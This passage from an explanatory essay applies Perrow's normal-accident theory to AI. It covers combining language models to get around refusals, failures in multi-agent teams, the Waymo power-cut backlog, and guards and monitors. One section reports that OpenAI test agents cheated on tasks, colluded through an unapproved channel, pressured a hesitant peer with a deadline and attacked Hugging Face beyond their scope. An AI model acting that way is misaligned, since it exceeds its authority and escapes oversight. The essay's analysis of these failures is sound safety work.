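| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Llama 2 70B is the clearest case. The last two models are harder to call safe, since each succeeded alone about a quarter of the time. Combining models also didn't always help. Mixtral did slightly worse with the smallest Claude model than alone. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that one language model wrote the questions and another judged the answers, but they argue that a jump from about 3 to 43 per cent is too large for this to change the conclusion. The models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the comparison between models used alone and in combination.

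Claude had passed because it refused, and Llama because it lacked the skill. In the combined system, Llama received help from Claude that a test of Llama alone couldn't include. Its input distribution therefore changed, as it did for the model that reads badly cropped images of traffic lights. If Llama's makers had required it never to write insecure code on request, it had a latent failure that its lack of skill concealed. For these reasons, and because the harm was deliberate, the experiment is a poor example of an interaction failure. But it is good evidence that testing models separately can't show that combining them is safe.

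Jones and colleagues add that any new release could create new risks, so a developer's test results can go out of date even if its own model stays the same.

### Teams of language models

Developers also combine models on purpose, for instance by having one agent plan a program, another write it and a third check it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular frameworks for building such teams. They analysed 150 *traces*, or records of what the agents wrote and did, and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure. Their full collection has more than 1,600 labelled traces. The failures fall into three groups:

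- **System design**, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents**, such as ignoring another agent's message or drifting away from the task.
- **Checking**, such as accepting a result without verifying it properly.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports one breakdown of the results, with about 42 per cent of failures in the first group and 37 per cent in the second, which leaves about 21 per cent for the third. The labels seem fairly dependable. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the language model Cemri and colleagues used as an automatic annotator matched expert labels with 94 per cent accuracy, with an agreement score of 0.77 after correcting for chance.

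The 37 per cent is not the share of interaction failures, because an agent that ignores a correct message from another agent may simply have made an error of its own. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) quotes definitions showing that the first group, in turn, mixes gaps in the design with cases in which an agent broke the instructions for its role. To find the interaction failures, someone would have to decide for each trace whether every agent did what its instructions required. Those instructions are in ordinary language, so readers would often disagree, as the judges of OpenAI's Model Spec did.

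Later work also suggests that the list covers only some of the ways these systems fail. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined failures developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and placed 63 per cent of them in types with no counterpart among the 14. When the researchers checked 50 of the failures individually, they judged that 39 didn't fit the list. They add that the older list makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

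*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different people and hold private information. The same act can then be loyal to one person and fail another, so whether an agent is correct depends on whose specification applies. For example, an agent that hides from a seller the most its client will pay is doing its job, but an agent that withholds information from the rest of a programming team is usually making a mistake.

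A team of agents may not be worth building. Cemri and colleagues note that teams often do little better than single agents on common tests. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding that single agents with the same tools and information often match or beat teams at a much lower cost. Designers can therefore sometimes remove the interactions by using a single agent, the kind of simplification Dulac and colleagues recommend.

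### Right answers lost in discussion

In some teams, each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and then answers again. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed multi-round runs on tasks that included medical questions, coding, finance and ethics. The failures came more often from agents not correcting an error or reaching a bad joint decision than from isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures first appeared after the agents had read one another's answers, and sometimes the group suppressed a correct answer from a minority of agents.

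A team can lose accuracy in this way even if no agent gets worse. Suppose three agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. The probability that at least two are right is:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A majority vote is therefore right about 78 per cent of the time. Now suppose the second and third agents always adopt the first one's answer. Each agent is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the team's accuracy falls to 70 per cent as well. The vote is also always unanimous, which a user could easily mistake for strong confirmation. Backups that share a weakness cause the same loss, but here the errors coincide because the agents communicate.

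Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving minority answers and checking the evidence before the group settles on a result. Since they collected only failed runs, their figures don't measure how often discussion does harm, and it may correct more answers than it makes wrong.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark (Fortune, 2025). Videos showed some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopping in front of the dark lights and others in the middle of junctions, forcing other cars to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

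Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also request confirmation that its choice is the safest one. During the Saturday outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

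Waymo doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times, but invented figures show how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. They keep up with eight a minute, but at 15 a minute the queue grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait half an hour. No car has sent more requests than it should, and each request would have been harmless on an ordinary day.

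By Waymo's account, this is close to a pure interaction failure. The cars requested confirmation as the company intended, and the harm came from many of them doing so at once. A test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, and neither did smaller outages, in which Waymo says its approach had worked well.

However, Waymo is describing its own product, and it doesn't say whether its design allowed a car to stop in the middle of a junction. If it didn't, some cars did fail. There is also no stated limit on how long a car may wait for a response, so nobody can tell whether the people answering requests met their requirement or had none.

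Stanford CIS points out in a comment that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a jam could require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the company treats each car as independent, for instance by having staff answer requests one at a time.

The backlog probably depended little on whether the cars' behaviour was learned. A hand-written rule that made every car send a query when its confidence was low would have produced the same backlog. The cars were alike and met the same unusual condition at the same time, so their queries coincided, just as the errors of similar backups do.

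Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". *CA*, a Mass Transit article about how the city handled the outage, describes a choice between playing it safe, which may obstruct traffic, and driving through so that other cars can move. If the cars send fewer requests, the queue is shorter, but more depends on each car's own decisions.

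### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

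OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

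There is good evidence that interaction mattered. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached some goals that none would likely have reached alone. They also found that, of 533 agents that had been using the channel for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because it had no authority to act against an outside company. Another agent sent it a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent then proceeded.

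But many of the agents broke their requirements, so this was not an interaction failure. Their instructions permitted only one way of solving each task, and Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope. The go-ahead gave the agent that received it no additional authority. Some agents declined to take part, so an acceptable response was available. The incident is better described as many agents exceeding their authority, with contact between them spreading the violations and making them more harmful. It may fit Perrow's definition of a system accident better.

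As with the lander's software, part of the problem is deciding which standard applies. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond the tools they were supposed to use. Agents had also contacted each other without authorisation during training, and OpenAI says training reinforced this. The agents' conduct broke their written instructions but resembled conduct that had earned rewards, so someone who treated the reward as the specification would have to call some of it correct.

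The number of agents matters too. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would ever start such a channel. If 20,000 agents run, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

These figures are invented, but the main channel did begin with a single agent, and more than 50 others were using it within hours. If agents can influence one another, a very low rate of misconduct per agent doesn't ensure a low rate for the whole group.

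After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. These results are early and come from the company itself. If they hold up, they support Narayanan and Kapoor, because the same weights were far more dangerous in one setting than in another.

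The incident also supports testing models individually, because how a model responds to pressure from others is partly a property of the model. The harm still depends on who applies the pressure. But a developer can give a single model an invented message from a colleague who has no authority and check whether the model obeys, without running a second agent.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope of their work and could remove confidential information from their report. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found errors in this analysis and expect they missed others. To measure how much the contact between agents added, someone would also have to run the same agents on the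 same tasks without that contact.

### What training agents together could cover

Developers could train several agents together and reward them for the team's result. An agent that ignored useful messages or gave up correct answers would then lower the reward, and training could correct it. Waymo could similarly train its cars together in a simulated city with limited staff, adding the total delay to the loss. The cars might learn to pull over instead of waiting in a junction. But the simulation would have to include an outage large enough to overwhelm the staff. A simulation based on the smaller outages Waymo had already experienced might never have produced the backlog.

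Training agents to cooperate can also create a hazard. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an approved tool, because that helps with large tasks. It believes this training led some agents to cooperate through other channels when the tool was switched off. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased as training went on. The agents had learned that cooperation was useful without learning its limits. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

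Joint training can also produce different results from one run to the next. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* reports that teams that learn how to organise their own collaboration can develop different communication patterns depending on the training data and chance. Like the models that D'Amour and colleagues compared, two such teams could score the same but behave differently on unfamiliar tasks.

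No single developer's training can cover other combinations. Anthropic could not control what people did with Llama 2 or train against models that didn't exist yet. Agents for a buyer and a seller have no shared result to optimise, because a better price for one is worse for the other. A developer can train its agent against a range of simulated opponents, but real opponents may behave differently.

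Even agents that were trained together change as their models are updated. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a new version of one model can fundamentally change how a whole system behaves, and advises retesting any updated agent. If a system uses agents from ten companies and each company updates its model once a month, the system changes about every three days.

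## Whether Perrow's analysis carries over to learned components

Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts depend closely on one another and interact in ways nobody planned. A network of agents from ten companies, in which some agent changes every three days, seems to fit that description. Several researchers have applied his theory to AI, though they give different reasons and don't all follow his definitions strictly.

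### Why researchers apply the theory to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI applications may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He considers them complex in Perrow's sense because operators can only infer from a model's behaviour how it reaches its output, and tightly coupled because they often act faster than anyone can intervene, as in high-frequency trading. Organisations can add to the danger, for instance when a deadline discourages developers from reporting odd behaviour.

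Maas overstates the problem when he writes that nobody can formally prove how such networks behave, since Katz and colleagues had proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks a year earlier. Those proofs concerned single outputs, and Bak and Tran later found collisions that arose from a series of outputs. Properties of a network can therefore be proved even when the system around it remains hard to predict.

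He also makes exceptions for courts, healthcare and transport. A court that uses a model to inform sentencing acts slowly, so people have time to notice a mistake. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, which encourages them to share what they learn from incidents. Neither condition holds between rival armed forces, whose automated systems could escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening.

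*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives an older example of a component that learns. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built controllers that kept re-estimating the properties of the machine they controlled. While the machine ran smoothly, its signals varied too little to determine those properties, so the estimates drifted. Nobody noticed until the controller suddenly made the machine oscillate. The oscillation produced more varied signals, the estimates recovered, and the machine ran smoothly again. This behavior, which engineers called "bursting", occurred only when the controller was running a real machine, so designers had no way to predict it. Bursting is a good early example of a latent failure between a learned component and a working one, because it could happen without the machine breaking.

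Bianchi and colleagues add two factors to Perrow's complexity and coupling. *Incompleteness* means that AI systems usually work only up to a certain level of performance, and may not work in one setting even if they work in another. They credit part of this point to a 2021 workshop paper by Chan, who warned about using models on data unlike their training data. *Availability* means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, whereas very few organisations can build a reactor. This multiplies the opportunities for an accident. If one system of some kind has a serious accident every 10,000 years on average, 10,000 copies will have about one a year between them.

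Coupling, as Perrow defined it, depends on how much slack a system has, so the number of connected models is a poor measure of it. A single model that trades shares may be tightly coupled to the market, while three models that write a caption are loosely coupled to any harm if an editor can discard the caption. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues thought that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. That was already doubtful for self-driving cars, since researchers had counted 18 models in Apollo three years earlier.

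Bianchi and colleagues suggest adding slack by asking a user to confirm an action before the system carries it out. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars also asked for confirmation, but they all depended on the same staff, so the requests delayed one another. A confirmation step therefore loosens the coupling only if the people answering can keep up with the requests.

### How strong Perrow's evidence is

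Writers on AI sometimes use "normal accident" more broadly than Perrow did. Bianchi and colleagues say that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded much as he had described. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, list Chernobyl and the loss of Challenger among the failures he identified. But Perrow excluded both. As *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) correctly notes, he concluded that they involved serious management failures and that the technology had not made them inevitable. His definition covers fewer well-known accidents than such lists suggest.

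An accident may also be inevitable only over a period far longer than the system's working life, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out in a reply that Williams and Yampolskiy report. Other researchers have studied high reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run hazardous operations with few major accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy use this research alongside Perrow's theory and list traits that such organisations share, including continuous training and a culture that encourages vigilance.

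Dulac and colleagues doubt that these examples refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers loosened its coupling, and the researchers who studied these organisations describe people with nearly complete technical knowledge of their operations. An organisation that relies on a large neural network can copy the training and vigilance of an aircraft carrier's crew, but it won't understand how the network behaves as well as the crew understands its equipment.

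### The argument that missing specifications make things worse

So far, the case for applying Perrow to AI would be much the same if people had written all the software by hand. The claim that learned components make hidden interactions worse than in conventional engineering needs a further argument, which has four steps:

1. Engineers find harmful interactions partly by reasoning from what each part is required to do.
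2. Learned components often have no specification complete enough for such reasoning.
3. Tests can't fill the gap, because nobody can list the inputs.
4. More harmful interactions therefore stay latent until people use the system.

Leveson's standard cases seem to count against the idea that engineers find interactions by reasoning from specifications. The chemical reactor and the Mars lander both had written requirements, and both were still lost or damaged. Engineers can also look for hazards without a complete specification. In a method called HAZOP, a team considers what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding phrases such as "is a lie" or "is biased" to this list. A team can do this for a language model without knowing how the model works.

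But specifications let engineers search for a mismatch without running the system, although they may still miss an interaction. An engineer comparing the lander's two documents could have noticed the missing sentence. The reactor's instructions had one rule for all alarms, so a reader could have worked out what the computer would do after any of them. Without such a specification for a learned component, a HAZOP team can still work out what would follow from a wrong output, but not which circumstances will produce one or what state the other parts will be in at the time.

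How often learned components lack a specification is also disputable, since it depends on the task. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, argues that if engineers could determine the expected output for every input, they could probably build the component without AI. ACAS Xu is an exception, because its engineers had the table of advice and trained networks mainly to save memory. One could also treat the training data as the specification, which is how Adelard describes it.

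However, the training data specify the right outputs only for the examples they contain. Adelard expects inconsistencies between the data and the requirements as the designers understand them. It also warns that a model is more likely to behave unexpectedly on inputs that are poorly represented in its data, such as those it receives when another component has failed. This matters for Perrow's analysis because the accidents he describes begin with several failures at once. If engineers collect the training data while the other components are working, the data will contain few examples of the inputs the model receives during an accident.

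Critics can accept this and still expect testing to find the dangerous cases, because engineers don't have to rely on random tests. Williams and Yampolskiy describe work by Uesato and colleagues, who trained a learning agent in an environment with disturbances chosen to cause failures. This exposed failures that random disturbances would rarely have produced, and the researchers could then include them in the training.

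Such searches are valuable, but combinations of conditions remain hard to cover. Suppose each of two components can face 1,000 unusual conditions, each present in one moment out of 10,000. Engineers need 2,000 tests to cover each component's conditions separately, but a million to cover every pair. If the conditions are independent, the particular pair required for a failure will occur only once in 100 million moments on average.

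With an ordinary program, engineers can often dismiss thousands of pairs together because the code treats them all alike. Adelard points out that this is rarely possible with a trained model, whose output may change abruptly between two similar inputs. Correct outputs on both inputs are therefore weak evidence about the inputs between them. Proofs like those for ACAS Xu can cover whole regions of inputs, but only if the network is small enough and the property can be written down.

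### Whether frequent errors reveal flaws early

Even if all this is right, the flaws of learned components may be found sooner than those of ordinary software, because learned components err so often. Bloomfield and Rushby say that unanticipated interactions among correctly working parts often cause failures in complex systems, but they concentrate on failures of the AI components themselves because current AI is unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure. A car whose pedestrian network is wrong several times a minute will fail early in testing unless the rest of the car can tolerate those errors. Designers therefore discover many mismatches early and build in tolerance that they might have left out if they had trusted the network.

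Frequent errors don't reveal faults with rare triggers. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with the safety engineer Philip Koopman's comparison of two systems that fail equally often. A *demand* is one occasion on which the system has to act.

| | Fewer, more common faults | Many rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of serious faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each one causes a failure | Once in 100 million demands | Once in 100 billion demands |
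| Serious failures overall | One in a million demands | One in a million demands |
| Faults seen after a billion demands | Practically all | About 1% |

If engineers repair every fault that appears in a billion demands, the system with fewer faults will almost never fail again. The other will still fail about once in 1.01 million demands, so about a thousand repairs will have made almost no difference. Bloomfield and Rushby expect general-purpose models to have minor failures less often as they improve, but see little reason to expect a significant decline in serious ones.

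A learned system can have both kinds of flaw. The errors that appear in the first week come from common conditions, so they are a poor guide to a failure that needs two uncommon conditions at once. The objection also weakens as networks improve. A network that is wrong once a month tests the rest of the car far less than one that is wrong six times a minute, so people may take longer to notice that a tracking program can't tolerate an error. Bloomfield and Rushby also fear that developers will reduce their external checks as they come to trust better models. Maas adds that people may not recognise warnings, because it can be unclear what a near-accident would look like in an opaque system.

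These replies make it plausible that learned components hide more interactions, but they don't measure the difference. Koopman's figures are invented, and ordinary software has rare faults too. Incident counts don't measure it either. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in eight, which suggests that most were accidents. But their count doesn't separate accidents caused by a bad model from those caused by how a model fitted its surroundings. The argument is most convincing for components that meet open-ended inputs, have no written standard and seldom go wrong in ordinary use.

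### If no part is ever correct

Leveson's definition of an interaction failure requires every part to have met its requirements. Another objection, based on this definition, is that if learned components never meet a complete specification, a system that contains one can't have an interaction failure, and the "worse" argument has no cases to apply to.

But to classify a past accident, investigators only need to show that each component was right at the time. A pedestrian-detection network that is wrong about thousands of possible images may still have been right about every image it received before a particular crash, so accidents involving learned components can still count as interaction failures.

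Perrow's distinction between component and interaction failures can be hard to apply to learned components. Suppose a carmaker requires a network to detect pedestrians in 99 per cent of the images that contain them, and the tracking program discards a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever the network misses her in one image. The network misses her once, the program discards her positions, and the car brakes too late. This looks like an interaction failure, because the network stayed within its permitted error rate and the program followed its specification. But if the carmaker had required a correct answer for every image, the same crash would count as a component failure, so investigators who agree on what happened could still classify it differently.

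Engineers' usual definitions allow both answers. Bloomfield and Rushby use a standard one, under which a system fails when it departs from its "explicitly specified or implicitly expected behavior". So the missed pedestrian is a failure if people expected the network to detect her, even if nobody wrote that down. Adelard considers it contestable whether an AI component can contain a "fault", because its behaviour comes largely from data and not from an engineered design. Adelard uses "error" for any behaviour that doesn't meet the design intent.

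The objection applies less to Perrow's definition of a system accident, because that definition requires small failures that combine unexpectedly and doesn't require any part to be correct. A wrong label or a bad distance estimate can be one of these failures.

The trouble for Perrow's definition is that learned components supply small failures too easily. Take the 18 models that are each right 99 per cent of the time, and assume their errors are independent. The probability that at least two are wrong at a given moment is:

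1 − 0.99¹⁸ − 18 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.014

At ten such moments a second, this happens about eight times a minute. An investigator could therefore find two small failures shortly before almost any crash, even one caused by a burst tyre. To call the crash a system accident, the investigator would have to show that the failures combined to cause it and that the designers had not foreseen such a combination.

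The choice of category matters mainly because it affects what people repair. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticizes people who work on AI for routinely ignoring the difference between a failed component and an accident in which no component failed. If the carmaker blames the network for the missed pedestrian, it will try to improve the network from 99 per cent to 99.5. It could instead have the tracking program retain a pedestrian for a second after the network stops detecting her, which would help with every brief miss, whatever its cause.

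### Limiting hazards without trusting the parts

That repair is one example of a general answer to the "worse" argument. Dulac and colleagues point out that engineers can often limit harm without a complete list of causes. Shipbuilders don't have to predict every way a ship might sink before they provide lifeboats. If the same is true of AI, engineers can often limit harm even when components are incorrect and some of the interactions among them are unknown.

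Leveson and her colleague John Thomas developed a method for this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its steps. For the carmaker, they might go as follows:

1. **Decide what to prevent.** The loss is a pedestrian's death. The hazard, a state that could lead to the loss, is a car that is too close to someone to stop in time.
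2. **Draw the controls.** The braking software controls the brakes and receives distances as feedback. Managers control when the company releases new software, and receive incident reports.
3. **List the unsafe control actions.** The software might fail to brake, brake hard for no reason with a lorry close behind, brake too late or release the brakes too soon.
4. **Work out how each could happen, and add requirements to prevent it.** If the estimated distances jump about, for example, the car must slow down.

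The carmaker can take the first three steps without a specification of the pedestrian network. The rule in the last step limits the harm from erratic distance estimates, whether they come from rain, a new version of the network or an unforeseen cause. Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three AI systems, including one that predicts sepsis in premature babies and one that generates images, and found that its main steps carried over with a few adaptations. Their case studies show that analysts can use the method on AI, but not how many accidents it prevents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) extends the method to the most capable models, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to trace how people could lose control of an AI system.

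Bloomfield and Rushby propose enforcing such requirements while a system is running. They place little or no trust in the learned component and surround it with *guards*, simpler parts that check its behaviour and step in when necessary. In their clearest example, an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a certain volume of air. A learned controller flies it, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position.

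The reasoning holds whatever the learned controller outputs. Let S be the set of positions and speeds from which conventional guidance can still keep the aircraft inside the boundary. Before each command takes effect, the guard calculates whether the aircraft will still be in S when the next command is due. If so, the guard lets the command through, and if not, conventional guidance takes over. An aircraft that starts in S therefore stays in S. If the aircraft receives one command a second, flies at 20 metres per second and needs 150 metres to turn round, the guard has to take over when a command would bring it closer than 150 metres to the boundary within the next second.

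Engineers still have to establish that the position is accurate, that the aircraft can turn in 150 metres and that the guard works, but these are all claims about conventional parts. For this one hazard, it doesn't matter how many undiscovered interactions could make the learned controller steer the aircraft towards the boundary.

### When the guard also has to recognise things

A guard for a car is much harder to build, because it has to know where the pedestrians are. If it relies on the primary system's perception, it can't protect pedestrians that system has missed. If it has its own learned perception, that can make errors too, and both systems may fail on the same difficult scenes. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can yet provide strong assurance for learned perception.

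The alternative is a crude guard without machine learning, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking, but this leaves many hazards uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite data on 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers, sorted into 37 categories, and a guard that only looks ahead can't deal with every category.

Guards also create new interactions. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose primary system correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. Both parts have done what their designers wanted, but a driver close behind may be unable to stop. To avoid this, designers have to make the primary system account for the guard's likely reaction, which ties the two more closely.

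Perrow argued that safety devices can themselves cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues describe an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Maas makes the same point about software that monitors AI, since it adds parts that can fail without anyone noticing or react unexpectedly.

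Bloomfield and Rushby propose arranging guards in layers, as nuclear plants do. One system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a simple, thoroughly checked shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, a cautious learned system could change lanes to avoid the unidentified box, so the emergency guard seldom has to brake. Only the last layer needs strong assurance, and the others make its interventions rare enough to tolerate. But this works only if the last layer can detect the hazard, so it doesn't fully solve the perception problem.

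Designers can sometimes change the task instead of adding a guard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus that runs on its own isolated track instead of a shared road, so it doesn't need AI to recognise pedestrians. Dulac and colleagues prefer this kind of remedy to extra safety devices because it removes interactions. However, the bus can go only where there is track.

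### Hazards that are hard to define

Lifeboats and boundaries work because people agree on what a sinking ship is and where the boundary runs. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards depend on well-defined safety requirements, since otherwise nobody can tell when the system has entered a dangerous state. Adding a guard to a learned component that has no specification could therefore leave the same problem unsolved, because the hazard may have no specification either.

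Rismani and colleagues observe that analysts have traditionally applied STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crash. People don't agree about many harms from AI, so Rismani and colleagues chose to treat every potential harm as valid. That includes everyone's concerns, but it doesn't tell a designer what to do when preventing one harm causes another. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) likewise describes a lack of consensus on how to diagnose and eliminate the new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a conflict between suppressing offensive material and protecting free speech. Someone has to choose a policy before engineers can build a guard to enforce it.

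Even an agreed hazard may be hard to detect. Suppose a bank removes race from its data to prevent racial bias in loan decisions. The model may still infer race from postcodes. A guard that doesn't know applicants' race can't easily check for bias either, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that it might need its own learned model to infer race. Adelard similarly notes that when systems plan their own actions, a good but unconventional plan may at first look just like a failure. A monitor could then stop the plan unnecessarily, or engineers could relax the monitor until it misses real failures.

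Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers can analyse the hazards of a system with a specific function, but that for a general-purpose language model they would have to consider every task and setting in which people might use it. Narrowing the function makes the analysis easier. For example, a medical advice system never needs its language model to explain how to make a chemical weapon, so its designers can block all such requests without deciding how a general assistant should handle them.

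They also warn against relying on safeguards inside the language model. These safeguards receive the same information as the rest of the model and share its misunderstandings, so it is hard to argue that they fail independently. A separate guard offers somewhat more assurance, but still only a modest amount if the guard depends on AI.

The systems reply therefore works best for hazards that conventional equipment can measure, including some important AI hazards. In the Hugging Face incident, a rule that no agent may contact an outside company's computers would have been far easier to state than a full definition of good conduct, but harder to enforce than a drone's boundary. A faulty drone may drift towards its boundary by chance, but those agents were working on tasks that required them to find weaknesses in software, and the software that confines them can have weaknesses too.

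### Failures that cannot be repaired

Engineers have usually coped with incomplete knowledge by learning from failures. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this process in aviation. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and regulators order repairs or ground an entire aircraft type, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Engineers can also build confidence gradually. When few aircraft are flying, they need evidence of safety for only the next year, and each safe year adds to the evidence for a larger fleet.

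Both practices assume that the people affected can recover from the failures that occur. In Koopman's example, engineers found practically all the faults of one system after a billion demands, but by then it had failed seriously about a thousand times. If a single failure were irreversible, they could never make the repairs. Rare faults would then matter even more, because a long run without failure can end with a fault that no earlier use had triggered.

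Bloomfield and Rushby accept this limit. They recommend *resilience*, the ability to recover after a failure, for many uses of new technology, but not as a direct answer to truly existential or irreversible risks. For those, they suggest adapting resilience methods to detect near misses, so that people can impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage. They tentatively suggest that claims of existential risk might call for failure rates as low as one in a trillion. They also criticise people who talk about such risks but rely on testing and *red teams*, groups that try to make a system misbehave.

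In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far more capable than people would be a case of this kind. They hold that current training methods can't reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend, and that nobody could try again after a failure. Their argument rests mainly on the system's goals and capabilities, not on Perrow or mismatched parts, but hidden interactions would make the situation they describe worse. Tests on weaker systems would be less reassuring if a dangerous combination could arise only once a much more capable model was connected to real equipment, as bursting arose only with a real plant.

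In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor take the contrary view that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did. If they are right about the pace, people would have more time to find and fix harmful interactions while the damage was still limited, much as the aviation industry has done.

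The disagreement determines whether learning from use is an acceptable plan. If failures are survivable and recognisable, a developer can release a system with unknown interactions, watch it closely and repair what goes wrong. If the first serious failure might be permanent, the developer needs a limit on the hazard that is in place before anyone uses the system and doesn't depend on the learned component being right. If nobody can define or enforce such a limit, the developer is left with Perrow's options for systems that could do extreme harm, which are to redesign them, scale them back or not build them. Deciding against one system doesn't require abandoning AI, which Bianchi and colleagues say is not an option.
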